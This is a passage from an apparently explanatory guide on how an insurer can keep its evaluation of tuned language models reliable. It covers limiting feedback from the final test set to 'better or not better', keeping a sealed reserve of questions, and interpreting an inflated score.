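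This only partly reassures the insurer, because even the smallest sets in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had 5,000 examples, and luck affects results far more in a set of 400. The insurer also looks at several results at once, including correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each subject. Allouah and Duchi show that detailed feedback can make a test unreliable sooner, because a version can then come out best in many ways. They attacked four public tests with thousands of artificial submissions. When the attacker saw only new record totals, it produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average, compared with 95% when it also saw results for each task. They leave open how often this happens in normal development.

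An easy precaution is to give the tuning team less information. Instead of giving agents a score, Bertran and colleagues told them only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. The agents did as well as they had with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. The insurer's team can use the development set for detailed diagnosis and receive only "better" or "not better" from the final set. Somebody outside the team should keep the full results and log every use of the final set.

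### When to open a sealed reserve

Dwork and colleagues point out that before methods with limited feedback existed, the only known safe approach was to collect fresh held-out data each time. The insurer can prepare to need fresh data by keeping a sealed reserve of checked questions that no model has yet answered, separate from the 120 reserved facts. When it needs 100 replacement questions for version 2, it writes 300 and seals 200 of them, chosen at random so that the reserve should be about as hard as the 100 in use. At $48 per question, the reserve costs about $9,600.

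The insurer should open the sealed set of 200 questions only for a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as giving the model to every claims handler, or when it suspects that the open questions have leaked or been overused. Suppose that after six more rounds of tuning, model C gets 74% of the 100 replacement questions right, compared with B's 60%, and nobody can explain the improvement. On the sealed 200, C scores 61%. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap between C's two scores could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 points, so the 74% is probably too high, and most of C's gain over B may not be real. The insurer should use the 61% for its decision and search the training data for the 100 questions.

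The insurer can use the reserve only once, because after opening it the team knows the result and will act on it. The 200 questions can then join the next version of the set, and the insurer has to seal new ones before it can repeat this kind of check.

If 1.5% of the answers in a sealed reserve also go stale each month, about 33 of its 200 would be stale after a year, so its records need the same links, flags and confirmations as the rest of the set. The people who maintain these records will see the questions and answers, so they should not be the people who tune the model.
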